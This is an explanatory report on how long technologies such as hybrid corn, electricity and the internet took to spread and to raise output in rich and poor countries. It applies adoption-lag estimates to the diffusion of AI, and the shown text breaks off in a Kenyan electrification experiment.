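# How long AI takes to change rich and poor economies

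## What an adoption lag measures

Technology diffusion, the spread of a technology among people, firms and countries, tends to be slow and uneven. Economists call the delay between a technology's invention and its use in a given country an adoption lag. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimate that this lag averaged 41 years for the technologies in their sample, which run from spinning spindles to 4G. Economists have measured such delays since the 1950s, first for seed corn in the United States and later for electricity, telephones, computers and other technologies around the world. An artificial intelligence (AI) system may do a task well in one country years before most people elsewhere use anything like it, and incomes may take more years to change as a result.

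Measuring an adoption lag in years requires choosing a start date and an end date, and there are at least four dates to choose from.

### Four dates

1. A capability exists. For AI this is the *capability milestone*: the date on which some AI system first performs a given task to a given standard.
2. People in a particular country can get a product with that capability, and it works there.
3. A given share of people or firms, say 10% or 50%, use it. Regular use in real work or services, as opposed to a demonstration or a test, is *deployment*.
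4. Output changes because of that use.

Hybrid corn shows how much an adoption lag depends on the starting date. Hybrid seed comes from a controlled cross and yields roughly 15 to 20% more than the older kind. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traced the modern breeding method back to at least 1918. Good hybrids reached farmers in the Corn Belt in the early 1930s, and farmers in the South only in the mid-1940s. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn land under hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that share after 1948. Those parts of Alabama were therefore more than 30 years late counting from the invention of the method, more than 12 counting from Iowa's adoption, and only a few counting from when seed suited to the South came on the market.

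The smallest figure is the fair one for judging southern farmers, because for years farmers in Alabama had no good hybrid to plant. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first where they expected the most profit.

Griliches had no direct record of when seed became available in each district, so he used the year hybrids reached 10% of the corn land. He checked this against yield trials, and the two rankings of districts agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.93). For seed, the second and third dates therefore nearly coincide. That seems a less safe assumption for software, which people in many countries can open on the day of release but may ignore for years.

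The fourth date can come much later, even in the leading country. Fink and colleagues date electricity from 1882. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in 1919–29 than in the decade before. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) cites the economic historian Paul David's estimate that roughly half of that increase came from the spread of electric motors in factories. Electricity therefore took about four decades from its invention to have a large effect on output.

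### The S-shaped curve

Most early research on diffusion dealt with the third date. It plotted the share of potential adopters who had taken up a technology against time, and the plot usually looked like a stretched letter S: slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a final level. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a particular S-curve, the logistic, to American states and crop-reporting districts. In the notation of Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, it is

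$$L_t = \frac{\delta_1}{1+e^{-(\delta_2+\delta_3 t)}}$$

where $L_t$ is the share of adopters at time $t$. The ceiling is $\delta_1$, the share at which adoption finally levels off. The speed is $\delta_3$. With time in years, a speed of 1 takes a technology from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years, and a speed of 0.5 takes it over the same stretch in eight. The remaining parameter, $\delta_2$, places the curve in time: adoption reaches half its ceiling at $t = -\delta_2/\delta_3$, so for a given speed a lower $\delta_2$ means a later start.

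One family of explanations for the S-curve treats adoption like an epidemic, in which people learn about the technology from those who already use it, so news spreads slowly while users are few. Another starts from differences between firms, where those that gain more from the technology or pay less to install it adopt first. Both can produce the same shape, so a good fit does not show which mechanism is at work. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) therefore treats S-curves as empirical regularities and warns against reading inevitability into them.

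In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fitted a more flexible relative of the logistic curve to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their diffusion curves had very similar shapes. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the true value, even when they used only the data up to 5% diffusion. That is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 30% would cover anything from 15% to 60%. The technologies in the database had also all gone on to mature, and no one can yet know whether a new technology at 5% will do the same.

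The ceiling is less reliable than the other two parameters. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because they were not profitable on poor land. Griliches expected such ceilings to move when better hybrids appeared. AI is improving quickly, so a ceiling estimated from today's users is close to a guess.

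### How much each adopter uses

More basically, a curve of the share of adopters doesn't measure how much each adopter uses the technology. It counts a firm as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. In Griliches's own evidence, almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids on the first try, and most began with a small part of it. Similarly, card payments per head equal the share of people with a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder, but a survey of card ownership measures only the share. Comin and Mestieri cite work by Gregory Clark on cotton mills around 1910, in which how intensively mills used spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity differences between countries.

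The S-curve often stops fitting once the data include how much a technology is used. Comin and Mestieri describe a test on 3,921 country-technology pairs, with measures such as electricity produced or card transactions per head. The logistic S-curve fitted badly in 53% of the pairs, most often because use kept growing and had no fixed ceiling.

On a logarithmic scale these measures tend to rise steeply and then bend towards a straight line, with much the same bend in every country. What differs is where the curve sits. A simplified version of the equation is

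$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t-\tau-D)$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the delay before the technology reaches the country. A larger $D$ moves the curve to the right. A smaller $\beta_1$ moves it down, so the country uses less of the technology at every stage, including in the long run. This work produces three measures.

The **adoption lag** is $D$, the years between a technology's invention and its first real use in a given country. Researchers seldom observe it. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, infer it from the bend in a country's adoption curve. If the curve is still flattening quickly, the country started recently. This inference assumes that the bend is the same in all countries. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*,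 tested that assumption and could not reject it for 94% of their technology-country pairs.

The **usage lag** is how many years ago a leading country, usually the United States, used as much of a technology per head as a given country does now. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito introduced it with the example of Uruguay, which in 1990 produced as much electricity per head as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. The measure needs a long record only for the leader, and it allows lags for technologies as different as tractors and telephones to be compared in years. It doesn't work when the supposed leader is behind. In 2002, many countries had a mobile-phone lag of zero because the United States was not ahead of them.

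**Intensity of use** is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to advanced economies, and corresponds to the downward shift. In their 2017 paper, Comin and Mestieri first remove the effect of national income on demand, so that the measure does not simply reflect poor countries buying less of everything.

### One invented example, several lags

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Someone invents a technology in year 0. In a rich country, 10% of people use it by year 5 and 50% by year 15, and the share levels off at 90%. In a poor country, 10% use it by year 12 and 50% by year 40, and the share levels off at 55%. Adoption follows a logistic curve in both countries. Each user in the rich country always uses the technology ten times a week, and each user in the poor country always uses it four times a week.

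| Meaning of "how far behind is the poor country?" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gap between the dates of 10% use | 7 years |
| Gap between the dates on which each country is halfway to its own ceiling | about 9 years |
| Gap between the dates of 50% use | 25 years |
| Usage lag in year 40, from the number of uses per head | about 31 years |
| Usage lag in year 60, from the share of users | about 44 years |
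| Gap between the dates of 60% use | none: the poor country never gets there |
| Long-run share of users, relative to the rich country | 61% |
| Long-run uses per head, relative to the rich country | 24% |

All of these are correct. If 10% counts as first real use, the adoption lags are 5 and 12 years, and the poor country looks only slightly late. The halfway comparison makes the poor country look better because half of its ceiling is 27.5% of the population, while half of the rich country's is 45%. Once use in the poor country has levelled off, the year when the rich country had the same level of use stays fixed at about year 16, so the usage lag grows by one year every year even though nothing in the poor country has got worse.

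Which figure to use depends on the question. The lower rows are more useful for judging when a technology will change a country's income, since a few early users hardly affect national output. The first row, or a date well before it, might matter most for the risk of a dangerous failure, because a single hospital or grid operator using the technology can cause an accident.

### Complements and income groups

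A country might stop at 55% because it lacks *complements*, the other things a technology needs to be useful. A car needs roads, fuel stations and mechanics, and firms often have to reorganise before a new machine becomes profitable. For AI, the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) lists gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) adds that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions. Breeders had to do something similar for corn in the South.

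Complements matter most for a *general-purpose technology*, one that, like electricity, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. The World Bank counts AI among these technologies and compares it to steam power and the internet, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*.

"Rich" and "poor" also need fixed meanings. The World Bank sorts economies into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income groups by national income per head. For the year to June 2026, the dividing lines were $1,135, $4,495 and $13,935. The Bank revises the groups every July, and a country can change group without growing richer. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because new census results cut its estimated population by 11.7%. A group's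 average use of AI may therefore change partly because its members have changed.

The first question about AI is how many years pass between a capability milestone and economic change in each income group. The second is where safety-relevant deployment will come first. Deployment is safety-relevant if failure or misuse could cause severe harm, or if evidence of dangerous behaviour would first emerge from it.

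## Estimates of adoption lags over two centuries

Four studies supply most of the evidence on adoption lags across countries. All four use the same historical database, CHAT (Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology), and the economist Diego Comin co-wrote three of them, so they are not fully independent. They suggest that new technologies now reach poorer countries much sooner than they did in the nineteenth century, but that poorer countries still use most of them far less than rich countries do. It is much less certain whether this gap in use has started to close since about 1990.

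### Usage lags for ten technologies

Comin and colleagues compared the use of ten technologies in up to 185 countries with past levels in the United States. Uruguay's electricity production per head in 1990, for example, matched the American level of 1949. In 1990 the average country was 58 years behind the United States in electricity and 66 years behind in cars. Of the 112 countries they discuss for cars, 70 had no more per head than the United States had in 1908, the year Henry Ford sold his first Model T.

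The average electricity lag grew from 46 years in 1950 to 58 years in 1990. Over those 40 years, the average country made the progress that the United States had made in about 28. The size of the change is uncertain because the averages cover different sets of countries (99 in 1950 and 127 in 1990).

Lags in newer technologies were much shorter. In 2002 the average country was 18 years behind in personal computers, 9 in the internet and 8 in mobile phones. This is partly because the technologies were new. Comin and colleagues date the internet from 1983, so no country could have been more than 19 years behind in 2002. They warned that it was too early to tell whether lags had really shortened or the technologies were just too young to have long ones.

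The same countries tend to be late to adopt each technology. Across pairs of technologies, the average correlation between countries' lags was 0.79. The correlation between electricity lags in 1950 and internet lags in 2002 was 0.81. This pattern is probably the most useful result for guessing where AI will be slow to spread. It doesn't show why those countries are late, because usage lags also correlate closely with income (0.76 on average), and low income could be either a cause or a result of using little technology.

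### Reading a lag from the bend of a curve

A usage lag mixes two things: a country may have started late, or it may have started early and still use little. The other three studies separate the two by fitting the bending curve with an extra term for national conditions. In simple form, their estimating equation is

$$y_t = g_t + \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t-\tau-D)$$

As before, $y_t$ is the logarithm of use, $\tau$ the year of invention and $D$ the adoption lag. The new term, $g_t$, is the part of use that national income and economy-wide conditions predict. The logarithm on the right represents the benefit of having more versions of a technology to choose from. Each new version of the tractor or the telephone adds less benefit than the one before.

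The estimation goes roughly as follows.

1. Economists first estimate the trend $\beta_2$ and the strength of the bend $\beta_3$ from countries with long, reliable records. Comin and Hobijn use the United States alone. Comin and Mestieri use the United States, Britain and France for most technologies. Other countries then get the same trend and the same bend.
2. They subtract the growth in use that income and the trend explain. The growth that remains comes from the logarithm, and in any year it equals $\beta_3$ divided by the number of years since the country started.
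3. They solve for the starting year. Suppose, as an invented example, that $\beta_3$ is 1 and the technology is electricity, which dates from 1882. If a country's use in 1950 is growing 5 percentage points a year faster than income and the trend predict, the country is 20 years in. It started in 1930, and its lag is 48 years. If the extra growth is only 2 points, the country is 50 years in, and its lag is 18 years.
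4. With the lag known, they work out $\beta_1$, the height of the curve once income, the trend and the late start are out of the way. The difference between this height and the average height for advanced economies gives the intensity of use.

In practice, a computer fits the whole curve at once rather than relying on a single year. Fink and colleagues estimate the heights and trends for a given set of lags, then re-estimate the lags, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

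Merchant shipping shows that a country can adopt a technology later than another but use it more intensively. From the tonnage of steam and motor ships, Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted the technology in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan's curve stayed steep for longer than Argentina's, which implies a later start, but it was also higher, which implies more intensive use. These dates are the ones that best fit the curves, and they may not match the arrival of the first steamship in any port. The equation also fits Japan's data badly because it cannot represent the destruction of nearly all of the country's merchant fleet in the Second World War.

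Comin and Mestieri calculate intensity by dividing the difference in height by an elasticity, which puts it on a scale of productivity. With the values they choose, a 1% difference in intensity goes with a difference of about 4.6% in the output that a country gets from the technology. The percentages are useful for comparing technologies but are poor guides to quantities, so an intensity of 46% for electricity doesn't mean that a country generates 46% as much electricity per head as an advanced economy.

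### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

Comin and Hobijn applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average adoption lag was 47 years in their 2008 draft and 45 in the version published in 2010. The median in the draft was 35 years. The average was higher because a few old technologies, such as steamships and railways, had lags of a century or more in many countries.

Adoption lags shortened throughout the two centuries. For each decade later that a technology was invented, it took an average of 4.3 fewer years to reach countries, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950. The acceleration began long before computers and post-war globalisation, so they can't be the whole explanation.

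Differences between technologies directly accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%. Countries' relative speed also changed over time, despite the strong correlation between old and new usage lags. For technologies invented before 1950, Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often had longer lags than sub-Saharan Africa. For later technologies, they were about as quick as the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Latin America went from faster than average to slower than those four East Asian economies.

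Comin and Mestieri extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and added estimates of intensity. They divided the countries into 17 "Western" ones, including Japan, and the rest. The average adoption lag was 42 years. Each later year of invention shortened the lag by about 0.8% in the Western countries and 1.1% elsewhere. The fitted trends put the rest of the world about 42 years behind the West for a technology invented in 1820, but only three or four years behind for one invented in 1983.

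Newer technologies arrived sooner, but the gap between how intensively Western and other countries used them was wider. For a technology invented in 1820, the fitted intensity outside the West was about 55% of the Western level. This ratio fell by about 0.5% with each later year of invention, which implies roughly 24% for a technology invented in 1983.

Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth to see how they could affect incomes. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of average income in Western countries to average income elsewhere grew by a factor of 3.9. In the model it grew by a factor of 2.95, about 75% as much. Slow arrival accounted for about half of the model's divergence in the nineteenth century, while the widening gap in intensity kept incomes diverging in the twentieth. When they held intensity at its early level, the model's income ratio was almost the same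 in 2000 as in 1820.

The 75% estimate treats 25 technologies as representative of everything invented in two centuries. Intensity also reflects anything that limits the use of a particular technology, including bad roads, scarce credit and political obstruction. Comin and Mestieri say they don't try to explain why use diverged. Their result suggests that a country can gain little from early access if use then stays low, but it doesn't show that giving the country more technology would have closed three-quarters of the gap.

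### Estimates for newer technologies

Fink and colleagues updated the estimates in 2026, covering 31 technologies in 139 countries. They added solar and wind power, electric vehicles, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. The overall average lag was 41 years, close to the earlier estimates, but the averages for individual technologies are more informative.

| Technology | Year of invention | Countries with usable estimates | Average lag (years) | Range without the top and bottom tenths (years) | Average intensity relative to advanced economies |
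|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 of 139 | 51 | 1 to 92 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 of 118 | 49 | 19 to 71 | 46% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 of 64 | 14 | 11 to 17 | 50% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 of 73 | 14 | 11 to 19 | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 of 45 | 6 | 1 to 9 | 44% |
| 2G networks | 1991 | 23 of 110 | 8 | 4 to 11 | 110% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 43 of 87 | 7 | 2 to 10 | 98% |
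| 4G networks | 2009 | 32 of 54 | 2 | −1 to 4 | 135% |

The percentages are exponentials of average logarithms. For electricity the average is −0.77, and exp(−0.77) is about 0.46, or 46%. For the internet it is −0.83, which gives 44%. A negative lag means that the fitted curve starts before the technology existed. Fink and colleagues accept such estimates if the error is no more than ten years, which is a generous margin for a technology with an average lag of two years.

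Recent inventions can also have long lags. Solar power took 56 years on average and electric vehicles 37. The lags for electric vehicles are counted from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype urban electric car, and nearly all of the 21 estimates fall between 33 and 40 years. Such similar lags in different countries suggest that everyone was waiting for a car worth buying, much as farmers in Alabama waited for suitable corn. Counting from the first demonstration of an AI system could also mislead, by including years before there was a product worth adopting.

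Fink and colleagues work at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) presents their results to a wider audience. Its main conclusions about diffusion are that adoption lags in advanced and developing economies are converging, and that the gap in intensity, which widened through much of the past two centuries, is now narrowing. WIPO credits the background research for that chapter to the same three economists, so the report is not an independent source for these claims.

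### Which estimates survive

Fink and colleagues began with 2,233 country-technology pairs, of which 1,275 (57%) gave estimates that were both plausible and precise. An estimate is implausible if it puts adoption more than ten years before invention, and imprecise if the lag is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Similar tests excluded about a third of the pairs in the two earlier studies.

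The losses are probably not random. Comin and Hobijn give three reasons for implausible estimates. Some data are too noisy to show a bend, and some begin long after the technology arrived, when the curve has already flattened. Sometimes the curve bends the wrong way, as it did in some African countries after decolonisation or civil war. The method therefore tends to drop some of the countries where diffusion was most disrupted. The test for precision may also remove countries that adopted almost at once, because their true lag is close to zero.

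The 2G series lost 87 of its 110 countries. The data start in 2000, nine years after the first launch in Finland, so many adoption curves had probably flattened by then.

The method also limits how long the estimated lags can be for all the recent technologies. An estimated lag can't be longer than the time between a technology's invention and a country's first year of data, because the equation takes the logarithm of the years since adoption, which must be positive. Comin and Hobijn also require more than ten annual observations, and their data end in 2003. To be included, a country therefore needed internet statistics by 1993, and its estimated lag could not be longer than about ten years.

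The longest lags in Fink and colleagues' data suggest that they left out countries that adopted a technology after a cut-off year, though they don't state such a rule. The longest lag is 10 years for the internet and 19 for both personal computers and mobile phones, which is what a cut-off in 1993 would produce. In their mobile network data, which run to 2023, the longest lags are 12 years for 3G and 4 for 4G, which would fit a cut-off in 2013. If this reading is right, the average of two years excludes countries that received 4G in 2016 or 2020.

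The long decline in lags before the computer age is better supported, because the records for technologies such as railways and electricity run for a century or more. For technologies invented since the 1970s, the measured lags are short partly because late adopters are missing from the data. Comin and colleagues had internet figures for 123 countries in 2002, but the sample behind the six-year average started with 45 countries.

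### How strong the evidence for recent convergence is

Fink and colleagues found that poorer countries were catching up in the speed of adoption for technologies invented before 1990. But for technologies invented later, they estimate that adoption lags fell faster in advanced economies, by about 7.0% for each later year of invention, compared with 5.4% in developing ones.

That comparison is too weak to support either convergence or divergence, and Fink and colleagues advise caution. The figure for advanced economies comes from 12 observations and has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the two groups. The regression also uses the logarithm of the lag, which is undefined for lags of zero or less. This presumably explains why it omits 3 of the 15 usable pairs for advanced economies, which would be among the fastest adoptions.

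The evidence that intensity is converging has a more basic weakness. Only three of the technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G, date from after 1990. The data for these three measure how many people live within reach of a network, not how many own a phone, pay for data or go online, so someone who has never used a smartphone counts the same as someone who streams video all day.

Coverage measures access, so including it among measures of use changes what intensity means. The electricity series counts kilowatt-hours, and the computer and mobile phone series count devices. A network operator can cover a whole district with a few masts, but residents still have to pay for handsets and data, so use can be very unequal even where coverage is nearly equal.

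The 135% for 4G is also hard to interpret. No network can cover more than 100% of a population, so if advanced economies cover more than about three-quarters of their people, no country's unadjusted coverage can be 35% higher than theirs. The figure is this high only after the model adjusts for income, trend and date of arrival.

The evidence for the upward trend is also weak. Fink and colleagues estimate that relative intensity in developing economies rose by 1.2% with each later year of invention after 1990. That estimate is based on only three technologies, with relative intensities of 110%, 98% and 135%. The second is the lowest, so the rise depends entirely on the third, 4G.

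Digital technologies that the studies measure by use or by devices show no such catching up. Relative intensity was 50% for personal computers, 44% for the internet and 43% for mobile phones, all below the 53% average for the 31 technologies. 2G networks, which are part of the same system as mobile phones, had a relative intensity of 110%. Some of this difference may come from timing, because the older series in CHAT probably stop in the early 2000s, the network data continue to 2023, and poorer countries acquired a great many phones in between. A fair test of convergence would need recent data on use, such as gigabytes per person, which none of the four studies has.

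Even coverage has not converged for the newest generation of mobile networks. According to WIPO, 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

The gap in intensity may also be larger than the published averages suggest. Fink and colleagues describe 53% as the average for developing economies, but their calculation appears to include the advanced economies, which average 100% by definition and make up 347 of the 1,275 usable pairs. Without the advanced economies, the average drops to about 43%, close to the 44% that the same economists found in a separate regression that distinguishes the two groups. The same adjustment would lower the 47% that Comin and Mestieri report to about 36%.

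The averages in the table above have the same problem. Fink and colleagues don't publish the mix of countries for each technology, but on average the 17 advanced economies have data for nearly 30 of the 31 technologies and African countries for about 12. If all 17 are among the 43 countries in the internet estimate, the average intensity for the other 26 is about 25% rather than 44%.

The panel studies can't yet settle whether poorer countries are catching up in the use of recent technologies. For AI, the safer lesson is their older finding that even where a technology arrived early, its use often stayed low for decades.

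### Three lags for the internet

Published estimates of the internet's adoption lag range from 6 to about 20 years, and all of them could be right. The overview of the World Bank's 2026 report puts the lag between richer and poorer countries at 20 years for computers and the internet together. That is more than three times the figure from Fink and colleagues, but the two estimates measure different things.

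| Estimate | Start of the count | End of the count | Countries | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fink and colleagues | Invention, in 1983 | Estimated first real use in each country | 43, including rich ones | 6 years |
| Comin and colleagues | Year in which the United States had as many users per head | 2002 | 123 | 9 years |
| World Bank | First use in high-income countries | Wide adoption in lower-income countries | Unspecified lower-income countries | about 20 years |

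The six-year average measures how long the internet took to arrive in a country. If the internet began in 1983, the average country in the sample first put it to real use around 1989. A university network with a few hundred users could be enough to start a country's adoption curve. The average also combines rich and poor countries, and the data requirements probably exclude any country that came online after 1993.

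The World Bank's figure measures the time to wide adoption, which comes much later than first use. It also covers only lower-income countries, which removes the early adopters from the average. Both differences lengthen the lag. However, the count starts at first use in high-income countries rather than at invention, which shortens the lag.

The nine-year usage lag falls between the two, but it is a different measure because it compares levels of use in a single year. It would have changed if Comin and colleagues had repeated the comparison in 2010. In 2002, 51 of their 123 countries still had fewer internet users per head than the United States had in 1993, when web browsers appeared.

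For AI, the six-year figure best matches the wait until people in a country first use a system for real work. The 20-year figure is closer to the wait until use is common enough to affect the economy. Neither includes the additional time before output rises.

### The World Bank's 80, 40 and 20 years

The 20-year figure comes from a series that the World Bank uses to show that technology is spreading faster. According to its overview, high-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries "adopted it widely". The lag fell to 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet.

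In the main messages that accompany the report, the World Bank describes the 80, 40 and 20 years more loosely, as the time each technology took "to reach lower-income countries". A technology can reach a country decades before it is widely used there, as the estimates for electricity show. The overview's wording is more careful, though it does not specify what share of people or firms counts as wide adoption.

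The series resembles results from the panel studies, but those results measure the lag from a technology's invention. In Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend for countries outside the West, that lag is about 79 years for a technology invented in 1820, 41 years for one invented in 1882, the date of electricity, and 14 to 16 years for computers and the internet. The World Bank describes something closer to the gap between the West and the rest, which the trends put at only about 42, 18 and 4 years, respectively.

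The World Bank's figures may be larger because wide adoption comes so long after first use. Or they may derive from lags since invention, in which case they overstate how far poorer countries were behind richer ones. Their resemblance to those lags could also be a coincidence, since the steam engine predates 1820 and 14 to 16 years is some way short of 20. The wording of the series doesn't show which explanation is right.

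All three studies of adoption lags found that lags shortened over time, so the direction of the series is well supported. The exact halving is better treated as a rounded summary, and the estimates give no basis for extending it to predict a ten-year lag for AI. Alongside the series, the World Bank notes that middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That figure measures early use in middle-income countries, whereas the 80, 40 and 20 years in the overview refer to wide adoption in lower-income ones.

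## Electricity and the internet: networks that arrived before they were used

The histories of electricity and the internet are detailed enough to suggest some of the reasons people and firms took so long to make much use of technologies they could already get. Averages across countries can't explain this delay. AI also depends on electricity and the internet, so the remaining gaps in power and connectivity limit who can use it now.

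### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electric motors

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. The large rise in American manufacturing productivity came only after 1919. The economic historian Paul David credited electric motors with about half of that rise, and in 1990 he compared the delay with the disappointing early returns from computers. He argued that factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor and much more from redesigning the factory around many motors, which most did only when they built new plants.

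*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine in a steam-powered factory turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Just turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

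Electric motors changed this system in stages.

1. In the 1880s and early 1890s, owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. From the 1890s, some factories used *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Workers could stop one group without stopping the rest, and departments no longer had to line up with a central shaft. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with workshops in six separate wings, which would have been very awkward to power from one long shaft.
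3. With *unit drive*, each machine had its own motor. A few manufacturers used it before 1900, but group drive remained common through the First World War and still had defenders in 1926. Once the overhead shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the plant and put up lighter buildings.

Savings on power gave factories little reason to electrify. Fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, saving less than 1% of costs. The gains in output were potentially far larger. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports are weak evidence, because they came from firms that had chosen to electrify, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors.

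National figures are more reliable and show the gains coming much later. The table combines Devine's data with a figure for 1919 from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). The last three columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital | Power capacity per unit of capital |
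|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 | 75 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 | 76 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 | 71 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 | 96 |

Anyone who surveyed factories in 1919 would have found that electricity was already common but had apparently done little for productivity. Electric motors supplied half the power by then, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1% a year over the previous decade. In the next decade it grew by more than 5% a year. Output per unit of capital fell by half in the forty years to 1919, then rose by half over the next ten.

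The last column roughly shows when factories switched to unit drive. Each motor in a unit-drive factory had to handle its own machine's peak load, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group. Power capacity per unit of capital barely changed before 1919, then rose by more than a third in a decade and kept rising into the 1940s. Most of the switch therefore probably came after 1919.

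### What held the factories back

Engineers had understood for years the advantages of unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor. By 1904, according to Devine, most observers expected it to replace other methods for nearly all large tools. David and Wright attribute much of the delay in adopting it to the factories already in use. Owners had little reason to scrap working buildings, shafts and engines, and adding motors to them brought only part of the benefit.

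Cheap power also came late, and many early adopters made their own electricity. Atack and Bateman's figures in *Power in manufacturing* imply that in 1909 about 64% of the motor capacity in American factories ran on power generated by the factories themselves. Utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, as large power stations and regional networks spread. This was partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could raise capital for bigger networks. Strong investment in the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build plants designed for unit drive.

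Counting from 1882 makes the reorganisation look slower than it was. Before 1885, direct-current motors usually had less than one horsepower, and in the early 1890s steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power. For the first ten years or more, most large factories had no good electric system to buy. The first factories designed around group drive date from the 1890s. The productivity surge came about 25 years later, and David's argument explains this part of the delay best.

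Later research supports the argument but attributes less to electricity. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major manufacturing industry groups in the 1920s, as one would expect if the cause was a general-purpose technology rather than separate inventions in a few industries. The capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, and output per unit of capital rose more where electrification had gone further.

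But labour also became much more expensive. Hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, because the war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Higher wages gave firms a separate reason to reorganise, hire more carefully and keep workers longer. Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading at the same time. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes, and a correlation across industries can't show how much would have happened without motors. David's estimate of about half is best treated as rough.

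### Who still lacks electricity

American factories could generate their own power if the grid was slow to arrive. Poor households mostly can't, or can afford only enough for a few lights and a phone. The World Bank (2026) reports that 655 million people had no electricity in 2024. The number was 1,141 million in 2010, according to *Tracking SDG7* (SEforALL 2026), a report on progress toward the United Nations goal of bringing modern energy to everyone by 2030.

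Access to electricity is almost universal in high-income countries and close to it in most regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, which has most of the world's low-income countries, over 560 million people have no power, more than two in five of the population. Mwangi (2026) reports in *Sub-Saharan Africa now accounts for 86% of Global electricity access deficit* that this number has hardly changed since 2010, when it was 565 million, while the region's share of the world total has risen from 49% to 86%.

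Africa has connected 453 million people to electricity since 2010, according to SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* (2026), but it has made little progress because its population has grown about as fast. Worldwide, 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million. SEforALL projects that 644 million will still lack power in 2030, only 11 million fewer than in 2024.

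Estimates of how many people lack electricity vary by source. The International Energy Agency co-publishes the tracking report but also makes its own estimate, which for 2024 was 730 million people, about 600 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*. The two estimates differ by 75 million, several times the fall reported for 2024, so that year's small improvement could easily be an artefact of measurement.

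Neither total measures how many hours a day the power works. A household with frequent blackouts can count as having access, and so can one that uses electricity only for a light bulb. Unreliable power also causes problems for mobile networks, whose masts need electricity. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (Shanahan and Bahia, 2025) discusses it as one of the obstacles to coverage.

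### An experiment with grid connections in Kenya

Many people without electricity already live close to a power line. In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) studied households within 600 metres of a transformer in 150 rural communities in western Kenya. They chose at random which communities got a discount on a connection. This makes the study especially useful, because electricity companies otherwise tend to go first to places that are already richer or growing faster, which makes it hard to tell what the electricity itself changed.

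Half of the communities faced the normal price of $398. The researchers divided the other half equally between three lower prices, and households had eight weeks to accept.

| Price of a connection | Share of unconnected households that took it |
|---|---|
| $398 | about 1% |
| $284 | about 7% |
| $171 | about 24% |
| free | about 95% |

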